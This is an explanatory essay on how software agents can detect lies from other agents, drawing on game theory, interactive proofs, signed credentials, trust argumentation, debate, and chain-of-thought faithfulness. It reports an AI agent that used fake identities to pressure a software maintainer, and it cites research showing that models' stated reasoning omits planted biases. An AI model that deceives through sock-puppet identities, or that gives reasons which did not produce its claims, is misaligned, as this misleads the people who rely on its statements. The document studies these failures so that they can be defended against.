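Suppose the true day is Thursday. If the supplier's agent says Monday, the competitor refutes this and the purchasing agent expects Friday, which is worse for the supplier than the truth. If it says Thursday, the competitor can't refute it and the purchasing agent believes it. The supplier's agent therefore does best by telling the truth, even though it has no proof.

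Here the purchasing agent knows how each sender is biased, but Lipman and Seppi's result requires only that it know the senders' preferences conflict. Their earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, gives trials, lobbying, political debates and advertising as settings where such conflicts arise. The method fails if the two suppliers have agreed to support each other's stories, because the competitor's silence then provides no evidence about the claim. It also requires a competitor that knows about the delivery, and a factory buying a rare part may not find one.

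### Choosing one fact to check

With only one sender, the receiver has to do its own checking. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, work out how the receiver should use a single check when two facts matter. The sender knows both facts, and the receiver knows only how likely each combination is. The sender always wants its request accepted, but the receiver wants to accept it only for some combinations. The sender makes a claim, and the receiver checks at most one fact, then decides whether to accept the request. A liar risks only rejection, so Glazer and Rubinstein expect every sender to say whatever gives it the best chance of acceptance.

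In one of their stories, an employer wants to hire a worker only if his average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers. In their numerical example, performance in each job is a score between 0 and 1, all pairs of scores are equally likely, and the employer should hire the worker if the scores add up to at least 1. The table compares three rules the employer could use.

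| Rule | Chance of wrongly accepting | Chance of wrongly rejecting | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the worker, check the first job, accept a score of at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Ask for both scores, check one at random, accept if it is as stated | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Let the worker choose a job, check it, accept a score of at least 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |

Letting the worker choose which job to present helps because he knows which has the higher score. A worker with scores of 0.3 and 0.8 should be accepted, but an employer who looks only at the first job rejects him. When workers choose, they all present their better job, so the employer has to raise the required score from 1/2 to 2/3. This rule still wrongly accepts a worker with scores of 0.7 and 0.1, and wrongly rejects one with two scores of 0.6.

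No rule has an error below 1/6 in this example. To see why some error is unavoidable, suppose the purchasing agent should order only if the supplier has both the part and a free van, but it can check only one of these. A supplier with only the part or only the van can say whatever a supplier with both would say. If the purchasing agent then checks the stock, the supplier with only the part passes, and if it checks the van, the supplier with only the van passes. If it checks nothing, it either turns away the supplier with both or accepts the two it should reject.

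Every response is therefore wrong for at least one of the three suppliers, so their chances of a wrong decision add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. They divide the square of all possible scores into non-overlapping groups of three like this one and show that the unavoidable errors add up to 1/6.

Checking at random works better when the claim is about how two facts relate. In another of their stories, a judge should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but has time to investigate only one testimony. Suppose each testimony can take ten forms and all 100 pairs are equally likely. Knowing one testimony doesn't reveal whether the other differs, so the lawyer can't persuade the judge with a single fact. But if the testimonies are the same, a lawyer who claims that they differ has to misstate at least one of them. A judge who makes the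 lawyer describe both, then investigates one at random, catches this half the time. This rule errs in 5% of cases, while every rule without randomness errs in at least 9%.

When a receiver can check only one of two facts, the best rule errs at most a third of the time. Suppose a share δ of senders deserve acceptance. A receiver that rejects everyone errs with probability δ. A receiver that asks for both facts and checks one at random errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because a sender that should be rejected must misstate at least one fact. The smaller of these two values is largest at δ = 1/3, where both equal 1/3.

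Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the receiver needs nothing more complicated than a fair coin to choose its response, and that it need not be bound by its rule in advance. Senders can behave in a way that is optimal for them and leaves the receiver no reason to depart from the rule after hearing the claim. This matters when agents come from different makers, because a supplier could hardly verify that a purchasing agent was bound by the rule it announced.

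A random check requires the sender to state every fact before it learns which one the receiver will check. The information-seeking protocol meets this condition for the premises of a single argument, because a challenged sender puts all of them on the public record at once.

### Questions that are hard for liars

A receiver that can check nothing may still be able to make lying difficult. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) begins with a hostess at a Tel Aviv bar who turned a customer away because the bar was full. She told him he could enter only if he was meeting a friend who was already inside, so he said he was. She could not check this, and he would not have known which lie to tell if she had not told him the rule.

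They assume that a liar starts from the true answers and changes them to meet the stated conditions. The wording of the conditions then matters, even if it does not change which answers pass. In one example, a receiver wants to find people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to all three scenarios. If it says "the second and third answers should be the same as the first", everyone can see how to pass. It could instead say that whenever two consecutive answers differ, the remaining answer must match the second of the two, with question 1 counted as following question 3.

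Only three equal answers satisfy both versions. But consider a person whose true attitudes are +, −, −. Questions 3 and 1 have different answers, so the answer to question 2 should match the answer to question 1. Changing it gives +, +, −. Now questions 2 and 3 differ, so the first answer should become −. If the liar keeps correcting in this way, the answers run through

+−− → ++− → −+− → −++ → −−+ → +−+ → +−−

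and never reach three equal answers. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

They tested the idea online with people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first said whether they went to bed before midnight, which of two cakes they preferred and whether they were born on an odd or even day. Then they saw six conditions that their answers had to satisfy to enter a prize draw. They answered again, knowing that nobody could verify what they said. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied the conditions.

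| First answers | Participants | Passed | Median time of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already satisfied the conditions | 104 | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Became acceptable after one correction | 180 | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Did not become acceptable after one correction | 261 | 36% | 317 seconds |

Lying was clearly harder for people whose true answers were further from passing, as the model predicts. Still, 36% of the last group passed, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Of those who could have passed by repeating their first answers, one in five failed. A program could try all eight combinations at once instead of correcting its answers step by step.

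In *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014), the receiver keeps its acceptance rule secret. It wants to find scholars who are interested in at least two of the fields law, economics and history. If it asks about each field directly, it accepts four of the eight possible sets of answers, so a liar who answers at random passes half the time. But a liar will always pass if they have noticed that every accepted applicant who said no to one field said yes to the other two.

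The receiver does better by asking whether the applicant knows each of three books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economics and history. In the model, a scholar knows a book if and only if he is interested in both of its fields. Someone interested in two fields therefore says yes once, someone interested in all three says yes three times, and everyone else says no to all three books. An honest scholar can answer without knowing what the receiver is looking for.

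Glazer and Rubinstein classify liars by which patterns each liar can see in the accepted responses. A liar of level *d* notices whenever the answers to *d* questions determine the answer to another. He then picks at random among the responses that fit every pattern he has noticed.

| Questionnaire | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions about fields | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three questions about books | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

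The receiver can lower the liar's chance of passing for level 1 to 1/3 by adding four questions. Only one of the four acceptable kinds of scholar would answer yes to each question. A liar who answers no to all four sees no pattern in the questions about the books, and none of his eight ways to answer those is acceptable. In another example, however, adding a fourth question raises the liar's chance from 3/4 to 4/5 because it creates another acceptable response he might give.

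A receiver that would accept many different profiles can make successful lying very unlikely by writing many questions in which no small group of answers determines another. Each question doubles the number of responses that look possible to the liar, while the number of acceptable responses cannot exceed the number of acceptable profiles. With 100 acceptable profiles and 20 questions, the liar's chance of success is at most 100/2²⁰, or about one in 10,000. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any fixed level, this chance falls towards zero extremely fast as the number of acceptable profiles grows.

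The protection disappears once the liar can work out the rule. If there are *n* acceptable profiles, a liar of level *n* − 1 is certain to pass any possible questionnaire. A liar with less insight can also pass if he copies an accepted response or knows what the questions are about. Someone who knows the subjects of the three books may guess that the receiver wants scholars with more than one field, and answer as such a scholar would. The model assumes that the liar can neither copy a response nor know the subjects of the questions, and Glazer and Rubinstein write that the receiver would be helpless against a liar who fully understood which responses it accepts.

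These assumptions are plausible for a person who fills in a form once and in a hurry, but much less so for a software sender, which may apply a thousand times under different names and learn from each result. Like the check in the last section, a secret questionnaire loses its value once the liar knows what the receiver knows, and each use reveals a little more about it.

### Asking for details that the receiver could check

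Psychologists have tested a way of questioning people that relies less on secrecy. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed the verifiability approach, in which an interviewer counts the details in a statement that someone could check, such as a card payment or a named companion. They reasoned that liars want to sound forthcoming but avoid details that could expose them. The interviewer therefore expects people who tell the truth to give more checkable details, and expects those details to make up a larger share of everything they say.

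Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, support this. The effect size in the table is the difference between the truth tellers' average and the liars' average, divided by the spread within the groups.

| Measure | Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach* | *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) |
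|---|---|---|
| Number of checkable details | 0.42 (20 comparisons) | 0.49 (28 comparisons) |
| Share of checkable details | 0.49 (18 comparisons) | 0.49 (26 comparisons) |
| Number of uncheckable details | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

An effect of 0.49 is useful but small for judging a single statement. If the counts follow bell curves of equal width, a receiver that sets its threshold halfway between the two averages classifies about 60% of statements correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. If 70% of senders are honest, a pass would raise the receiver's confidence that a sender is honest from 70% to about 78%.

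The effect itself is also in doubt. Both meta-analyses call for replications, and Palena and colleagues add that the approach needs field studies. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* found a much larger effect when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and a smaller one when experimenters gave people an incentive to appear credible. The effect may therefore be smaller for the purchasing agent, since a supplier who wants an order has such an incentive.

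It is also unclear how much the restriction to checkable details adds. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, cite an effect of 0.55 for the total number of details, checkable or not. They report that this total is of little use to practitioners, partly because practitioners can't count details during an interview. A program could count them easily, but it would first need a definition of a detail. *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection* (2023) identifies several problems in how researchers look for signs of lying and code what people say.

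All these figures come from people. A person who lies has to invent details, remember them and worry about each one, but a program can produce fifty plausible order numbers at no cost. Counting checkable details therefore seems a poor test for software senders unless the receiver also looks some of them up. If it does, it can choose them at random after the sender has stated them all, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's example of the two witnesses. (Experiments with follow-up questions to language models come later.)

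### Rules for a builder

The results support several practical rules, each of which depends on conditions that a builder should check first.

| What the receiver should do | What this depends on |
|---|---|
| Ask for a specific record and treat a refusal as the worst answer | The sender has the record and cannot forge it, and honest senders have no other reason to withhold it, such as a duty of confidentiality |
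| Ask a competitor to refute the claim | The competitor has opposed interests and can prove a false claim false |
| Let the sender choose which fact to prove, and set a high standard | A better value of either fact always makes the claim more credible, and the receiver knows roughly how common each combination is |
| Have the sender state all the facts, then check one at random | The sender cannot predict the choice or change its statement afterwards |
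| Ask indirect questions and keep the acceptance rule secret | The sender cannot work out the rule from the questions or from earlier decisions |
| Ask for details that someone could look up, and look some of them up | The receiver has access to a source that the sender does not control |

Only the indirect questions need a secret acceptance rule. Even if a supplier knows that the purchasing agent checks one premise in two at random, its chance of getting a false premise through is still only one half. Builders should therefore rely least on indirect questions in an open system, where senders can try again and share what they learn.

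The other rules require proof or a check from outside the conversation. For the purchasing agent, this could be the warehouse manager's word, a competitor's shipping notice or a delivery scan, and each is only as reliable as its source.

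## Looking beyond the receiver's own knowledge

A purchasing agent that knows nothing about the warehouse accepts the supplier's premise by default, however skeptical it is. To check the premise, it needs information that the supplier's agent doesn't control. This could be a proof or record that the supplier can't forge, the supplier's past statements, or another agent that gains by finding the error.

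### Proofs the receiver can check

Some claims can come with a proof that makes trust in the sender unnecessary. George Necula described such a scheme in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). It was meant to let a computer run a program from an unknown source with a guarantee that, for example, the program would use only the memory allowed to it.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy.
2. The sender supplies the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
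3. The receiver computes a logical formula from the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The receiver runs a small checker, which goes through the proof step by step and confirms that it proves this formula.

The sender does the hard work of finding the proof. The receiver needs to trust only its own policy and tools, and the checker is small enough to inspect. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula changes and the proof usually no longer proves it. If the proof is still valid for the new formula, the altered program is safe too.

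An agent could treat arguments the same way. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises is co-NP-complete, but if the sender writes out every step of the derivation, the receiver only has to check those steps. However, some valid conclusions may have no short derivation.

A proof also covers only what the policy states, so a program proven to stay within its memory limits may still calculate the wrong price. A derivation can establish that a part is in a warehouse only if it starts from some premise about the warehouse.

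Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, replace the written proof with a series of random questions. The receiver accepts a small chance of being deceived, which it can calculate. The sum-check protocol, published by Carsten Lund and colleagues in the early 1990s, shows how this works.

Suppose a formula gives a number for every combination of yes-or-no choices, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the sender claims to know the total of these numbers. For two choices, let the formula be g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y. The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true total is 10, but the sender claims 12. The sender and receiver both calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

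1. The receiver asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a function of x. The true answer is 4x + 3.
2. It adds the values of the sender's function at x = 0 and x = 1, which should give the claimed total. The true function gives 3 + 7 = 10, so the liar has to send a false one, such as 6x + 3, which gives 3 + 9 = 12.
3. The receiver picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 20. The liar's function gives 123, which leaves 22.
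4. The receiver works out g(20, 0) + g(20, 1) from the formula and gets 20 + 63 = 83. This is not 22, so the claim is false.

Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point. The lines 6x + 3 and 4x + 3 meet at x = 0, so the liar escapes detection with probability 1/101.

With 30 two-way choices there are about 1.07 billion combinations. The receiver fixes the choices one at a time at random values and evaluates the formula only once, at the end. If the calculation is modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion and the formula contains no squares or higher powers, the receiver accepts a false total with probability at most 30 in 2.1 billion, or about one in 70 million.

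Checking the sender's line at one random point is far more effective than checking one premise at random, which misses a single false premise among ten nine times out of ten. A sender who lies about the total must also send a false line, and a false line is wrong at 100 of the 101 points the receiver might choose. The sender must commit to the line before learning which point the receiver has chosen.

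The same technique can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, by proving that the number of counterexamples is zero. Adi Shamir proved in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes all the questions about supports and undercuts whose complexity Parsons and colleagues worked out. However, the honest sender may need an enormous amount of computing power to answer. The receiver must also have the formula, and no formula exists for facts such as what a supplier has in stock.

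### Signed records and credentials

Facts about the warehouse have to come from someone who has seen it, such as a carrier that scanned the part on arrival. If the carrier signs the scan record digitally, the supplier's agent can pass it on but can't change it undetected. The carrier computes the signature from the text of the record and a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can test the signature, and the test fails if one character of the record has changed.

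A valid signature proves that someone with the carrier's private key signed exactly this text. If the carrier has kept its key safe, and the purchasing agent knows that the key belongs to the carrier, the signature shows that the carrier made the statement and that nobody has altered it. It does not show that the statement is true, because the carrier's employee may have scanned the wrong box or taken a bribe, or the part may have left the warehouse since. The supplier's agent can also choose which signed records to pass on, and may withhold the one for the part's departure.

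The signature on an old record stays valid, so a supplier could reuse last month's scan. To prevent this, the purchasing agent can send the carrier a fresh random number and ask for a new signed statement that includes it. The carrier then has to answer questions, which takes more work than forwarding a file.

By 2026, agent builders have several standards that can give a receiver evidence beyond its own knowledge. The A2A specification lets a provider sign the card that describes its agent. The signature lets a receiver detect changes to the card, but doesn't show that the agent has the skills the card lists. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access. A token can therefore show that a client has permission to use a server, such as one that gives access to a stock database, but not that the client reports the database's contents truthfully.

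The World Wide Web Consortium's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, a standard since May 2025, is more general. An issuer signs claims about someone, the holder presents them, and a verifier checks the signature and whether the credential has expired or been withdrawn. A trade association could issue a credential certifying that a supplier's stock records passed an audit. The standard states that verifying a credential does not involve judging whether its claims are true.

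A signature therefore means that the purchasing agent trusts the carrier or the auditor instead of the supplier. This is an improvement if the carrier has less reason to lie about the part and is better able to know where it is, but it helps little if the supplier owns the carrier.

Signatures are also useful on the supplier's own messages. If the supplier's agent signs what it says, it cannot later deny having said it, so the purchasing agent can show those statements to others.

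### Arguing about how far to trust a source

An agent can reason about a source's reliability as it does about anything else, by constructing arguments and looking for objections. Parsons, Atkinson and colleagues (2014), in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning about Trust*, collect common patterns of such arguments, each with questions that can expose a weakness. One may trust a source because of direct experience with it, its expertise, its position in an organisation or its reputation, or because it would have too much to lose by lying. Another ground is indirect experience, as when one infers that a restaurant probably serves good food because it is always full. But the restaurant may just be fashionable, or its owners may be giving free meals to friends.

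Some of these patterns give a reason to rely on a source without any evidence that it is right. A driver who is lost and late for a meeting has good reason to ask a stranger the way, because driving on blindly would be worse, but that reason is not evidence that the stranger knows the way. A purchasing agent with only one possible supplier may be in the same position, and a builder should keep such reasons separate from evidence about the supplier's reliability.

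Trust also depends on the subject. In the proceedings *Seventh International Workshop on Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems* (McBurney, Rahwan and Parsons, 2010), Parsons, McBurney and Sklar use a picnic as an example. Carol may be a terrible source of information about parks but always bring the chicken she promised. They also distinguish trust in someone's work from trust in their recommendations, since a supplier that always delivers on time may be a poor judge of other suppliers.

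The receiver can use such judgments when checking reasons only if it knows where each premise came from. In *Using argumentation to reason about trust and belief*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2012) link every premise to the agent that supplied it, so that belief in a conclusion depends on trust in its sources. They represent trust as a network of agents with a value on each link. If the purchasing agent trusts another factory's agent at 0.8, and that agent trusts the supplier at 0.6, the purchasing agent can take the smaller value, 0.6, or the product, 0.48, as its own trust in the supplier. They acknowledge that trust passes along a chain only under certain conditions, which may not hold if, for example, the other factory has bought only screws from this supplier.

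Parsons, Tang and colleagues (2011), in *Argumentation-based reasoning in agents with varying degrees of trust*, add such a network to the system of supports, undercuts and commitment stores. The receiver believes a premise to the degree that it trusts the premise's source, and an argument is as strong as its weakest premise. They prove that if an argument from trusted agents is acceptable, a new argument from less trusted agents cannot overturn it.

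The guarantee fails if the receiver calculates an argument's strength by multiplying the values of its premises. An argument with one premise, from an agent trusted at 0.7, has strength 0.7. An argument with two premises, each from an agent trusted at 0.8, has strength 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it is weaker than the argument from the less trusted agent.

The guarantee also has a drawback. The receiver must scale down everything it hears so that it believes no statement from another agent more than its own weakest belief. A purchasing agent with an unreliable count of the warehouse would then reject a true report from the supplier because of that count, unless it trusted the supplier completely.

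Parsons and colleagues show how the receiver can set a trust threshold. If the receiver is certain of its own beliefs and believes a conclusion more strongly than the threshold, agents it trusts less than the threshold cannot change whether that conclusion is acceptable. The threshold helps with acceptance by default, because the receiver can refuse to act on an unopposed claim from a supplier it distrusts. This protection depends on the trust values, which the system assumes rather than learns.

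### Lowering trust after a bad reason

The numbers invented earlier for a single fabricated premise show how a receiver could learn these values. Honest assertions passed the check 95% of the time and lies 80% of the time. Suppose now that each sender is either always honest or always lying, and that 70% are honest. If the purchasing agent refutes a premise, the probability that the sender is honest becomes

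0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.37

Each pass raises trust only slightly, so the sender then needs about eight passes to get back to 0.70. This is one justification for the common reaction in Parsons and colleagues' restaurant example, where a single bad meal may reduce trust disproportionately.

Real senders are rarely so consistent. A supplier may tell the truth about a hundred small orders to build a good record and then lie about a large one. The purchasing agent can limit the damage by treating a good record on small orders as only weak evidence about large ones.

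It also matters who made the mistake behind a bad reason. If the supplier's agent passed on a signed scan that turned out to be wrong, the purchasing agent should lower its trust in the carrier more than in the supplier. If the supplier's agent altered the scan, the signature won't verify and the carrier is not to blame. The receiver can distinguish these cases by linking premises to their sources.

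### Contradictions over time

Suppose the supplier's agent said on Tuesday that the part was in the warehouse, and says on Thursday that the manufacturer will ship it on Monday. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) discusses an earlier method that treats such contradictions as evidence of deceit. The method looks at chains of the sender's own arguments in which each argument attacks the next. It flags deceit if two arguments that the sender presented as acceptable are an odd number of attacks apart. If X attacks Y directly, for example, nobody can accept both. An even number is not suspicious, because if X attacks Z and Z attacks Y, then X defends Y.

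Arisaka and colleagues use the party game Mafia to show that this method can flag honest statements as deceit and fail to detect lies. Three players remain: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and a civilian who knows only its own. The civilian first accuses the detective, then listens to the others and accuses the killer instead. The method flags this as deceit, although the civilian honestly changed its mind. The killer claims to be the detective and accuses the real one. The method does not detect these lies because the two statements do not contradict each other.

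Their own test compares what a player claims with what the receiver thinks that player knows. The detective knows who the killer is, and knows that the killer knows it too. So when the killer claims to be the detective, the detective can conclude that this is a lie. The civilian lacks this knowledge and cannot tell whether the killer is lying.

The result then changes the receiver's trust. Detected deceit never raises trust and detected honesty never lowers it, but Arisaka and colleagues leave open how large the change should be. They also note that a liar can avoid detection by being vague. For example, the killer could suggest that the detective might be bluffing, which would not contradict anything the killer is known to know. Their paper contains no experiments.

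Unlike the check on reasons, this check can test the sender's sincerity, because evidence of what the sender knows can rule out that it honestly believed its premises. Suppose the manufacturer shows the purchasing agent a signed order in which the supplier wrote that morning that its last part was gone. If the supplier's agent says that afternoon that the part is in the warehouse, it is either lying or doesn't know what its own company wrote.

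Without such evidence, the purchasing agent can still ask what changed between Tuesday and Thursday. An honest supplier might point to a correction made to its stock record on Wednesday, with a date and an author that the purchasing agent can ask about, while a lying supplier has to invent such a correction.

### Learning from earlier reasons

The reasons a sender gives can also help a receiver predict its later behaviour. In the 2010 workshop volume, Chukwuemeka Emele and colleagues report a simulation in which one agent asks four others for resources. Each of the four has private policies about what it may provide, for what purpose, where and on which day. A refusal may mean that a policy forbids the request or just that the resource is in use. In one version, the requesting agent can ask why it was refused. The other agent then names a policy, says that the resource is not available, or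 declines to tell.

The agent uses what it hears to learn the policies. Emele and colleagues compared three learning methods and a simple lookup table of past outcomes, running each 100 times. The results table shows the average percentage of policies each predicted correctly.

| Method | 1,000 tasks, without / with reasons | 3,000 tasks, without / with reasons | 6,000 tasks, without / with reasons |
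|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | 66.7 / 67.7 | 78.7 / 94.1 | 90.6 / 99.2 |
| Comparing with similar cases | 65.2 / 71.1 | 75.3 / 92.0 | 82.0 / 98.4 |
| Decision tree | 58.3 / 60.3 | 75.1 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 95.6 |
| Table of past outcomes | 65.1 / 66.3 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 81.3 / 84.7 |

Reasons helped every method. The gain was small for most methods after 1,000 tasks and considerable by 3,000, so a purchasing agent that deals with a supplier ten times a year should not expect much benefit. The task was also easier than most real ones, because there were only 375 possible combinations of resource, purpose, place and day.

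The simulation does not include false explanations. An agent that says "not available" to conceal a policy would teach the other agent that no policy exists, which may be worse than giving no reason at all. The purchasing agent, however, finds out on Friday whether the part has arrived, so it can learn only from reasons it has compared with the outcome.

### A rival that looks for the false premise

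A competitor's agent may know things about the supplier that the purchasing agent doesn't, and it gains if the supplier loses the order. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei propose training AI systems through a similar conflict because they expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge who could not have found the answer alone decides which one wins and which loses.

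A judge with little time benefits because the rival chooses what to check. Suppose the supplier's agent claims to have 5,000 items on 1,024 shelves, and the purchasing agent can have someone count only one shelf.

1. The supplier's agent states how many items are on each half of the shelves. The two numbers must add up to 5,000.
2. The competitor's agent says which half is wrong.
3. The supplier's agent divides that half in the same way, and so on.
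4. After ten rounds, one shelf is left, and the purchasing agent has it counted.

If the total is false, at least one half is false at every stage, so a competitor that knows the shelves can always lead the purchasing agent to a shelf whose stated count is wrong. If the total is true and the supplier's agent answers truthfully, the competitor can only lead it to a shelf whose stated count is right. The purchasing agent doesn't need to know anything about the shelves in advance, and the competitor doesn't have to prove anything beyond what counting that one shelf shows.

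Irving and colleagues express the benefit in terms of computational complexity. A judge limited to polynomial-time calculations can check answers to problems in NP if a single sender supplies the proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs have the same reach, but debate doesn't require the judge to use random numbers or algebra. It does require a rival that can find the other debater's mistakes and wants to expose them.

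A rival may know that a claim is false and still be unable to find the mistake. Suppose a sender claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Quick tests show that it is not, so the rival knows it has a factor. The sender divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. At least one of these statements is false, but to tell which, the rival may have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for numbers of that size on an ordinary computer. If only one range contains a factor and the rival guesses, it is wrong half the time, and in a long debate it must make many such guesses.

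Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The sender in the example doesn't have to know where its mistake is. In this case the rival could show the judge the quick test instead, but for many questions it may have no such shortcut.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offer a theoretical answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One agent, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how probable each smaller claim is, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

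A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the prover's argument has 100 steps, and the estimator suspects that one is false but can't tell which, so it gives each step a 0.99 probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the argument as a whole is unconvincing. If a dishonest prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

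The same calculation could defeat an honest prover with 100 true steps, since small doubts about each of them add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest side has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. It is unclear how many practical questions have such arguments. (Experiments with debate between language models come later.)

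### Agreement, collusion and fake identities

Debate, like the simpler method of asking a competitor for a refutation, fails if the two sides collude, because the competitor's agent can then point to a correct shelf every time. A builder who trains both debaters can reward each for defeating the other, but a purchasing agent in an open market has to infer from the companies' interests whether they are competing.

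A receiver might instead ask many agents and believe them if they agree. Suppose each agent is right about the part with probability 0.7, and the purchasing agent has no view of its own. The table gives the probability that a unanimous answer is correct. In the last column, the purchasing agent thinks there is a 10% chance that one agent, itself right with probability 0.7, controls all the others.

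| Agents that agree | All certainly independent | 10% chance of a single controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 50 | Over 0.99 | 0.70 |

If the receiver even slightly suspects that fifty agents are under common control, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's assertion. Fifty independent agents that are each wrong three times in ten would almost never all agree, so unanimity suggests that one agent controls them all. If that agent also has a reason to lie, their agreement is even weaker evidence.

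A software agent can create extra identities with almost no effort. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper and argued that a system can practically never rule it out without a trusted authority to certify identities. A sender can also escape a bad record by taking a new identity.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer rejected the code. A maintainer can read and test code, and the result of a test doesn't depend on how many people recommend the code. If ten customers tell a purchasing agent that a part is in stock, the agent has no such test unless one of them provides a record it can verify.

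A receiver can also protect itself by how it combines recommendations. Parsons and colleagues consider adding up the trust values that reach an agent by different routes, averaging them, or taking the highest. If the purchasing agent adds them up, a supplier can gain trust by creating a hundred fake customers that each recommend it a little. If the purchasing agent takes the highest value, the fake customers add nothing beyond the strongest single recommendation. If trust along a chain is never greater than its weakest link, fake customers that only the supplier vouches for cannot be trusted more than the supplier.

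Credentials can make fake identities expensive if an issuer gives only one to each registered company and the purchasing agent ignores agents without one. But this also excludes honest newcomers that don't have a credential yet, and separate companies can still agree to tell the same lie.

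## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its actual reasons

In the dialogue protocols described earlier, an honest sender answers "why?" using the beliefs that led it to make the assertion. Many agents now run on language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. When challenged, such an agent generates its reasons as new text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that this is a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given. It is not guaranteed to draw on whatever produced that answer.

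A stated reason is faithful if it produced the assertion. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A stated reason is sound if its premises are true and the assertion follows from them.

Suppose the supplier's agent runs on a language model and is instructed to promise delivery by Friday whenever a customer seems about to leave. It promises Friday, and when the purchasing agent asks why, it says the part is in the warehouse and parts in the warehouse arrive by Friday. This reason is unfaithful, because the instruction produced the promise, but it may still be sound. If the warehouse manager confirms both premises, the purchasing agent can rely on delivery by Friday, whatever led the supplier's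 agent to promise it.

An agent's stated reason can be its actual reason and still not support its claim. For example, an agent that misreads a line in a stock record and then cites that line accurately reports how it reached its false claim.

A receiver who wants to know whether a claim is true can check the stated reason and ignore where it came from. Sincerity, however, depends on what the sender believed when it made the assertion, and a reason that played no part in the assertion is not evidence of that belief. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) responds to the charge that models cannot explain themselves. It argues that people who explain a remark don't report the activity of their neurons either, but give reasons that would make sense of the remark if true. This is a fair defence of using such reasons to check whether a claim is true, but it doesn't make them evidence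 that the agent was sincere.

A receiver that proves an explanation unfaithful has not shown that the sender lied, because the sender may believe it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites experiments, published by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people explained their preference for one item over another with plausible reasons that had not determined their choice. Patients with certain brain injuries do the same and believe what they say.

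### Planted biases and altered reasoning

Researchers can't simply read a model's actual reasons from its program, so they plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models solved examples that contained a bias, such as a pattern in the position of the right answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' final answers then followed the bias, while their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons without mentioning it.

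Researchers call the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues altered this text to see whether the answer changed. The written steps clearly affected the answer to one question, which asked what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

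The table shows results for four of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions the researchers used. The last two columns average over all the places where they cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 would mean the answer never changed.

| Questions | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% / 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
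| LogiQA (logic) | 42% / 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 68% / 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
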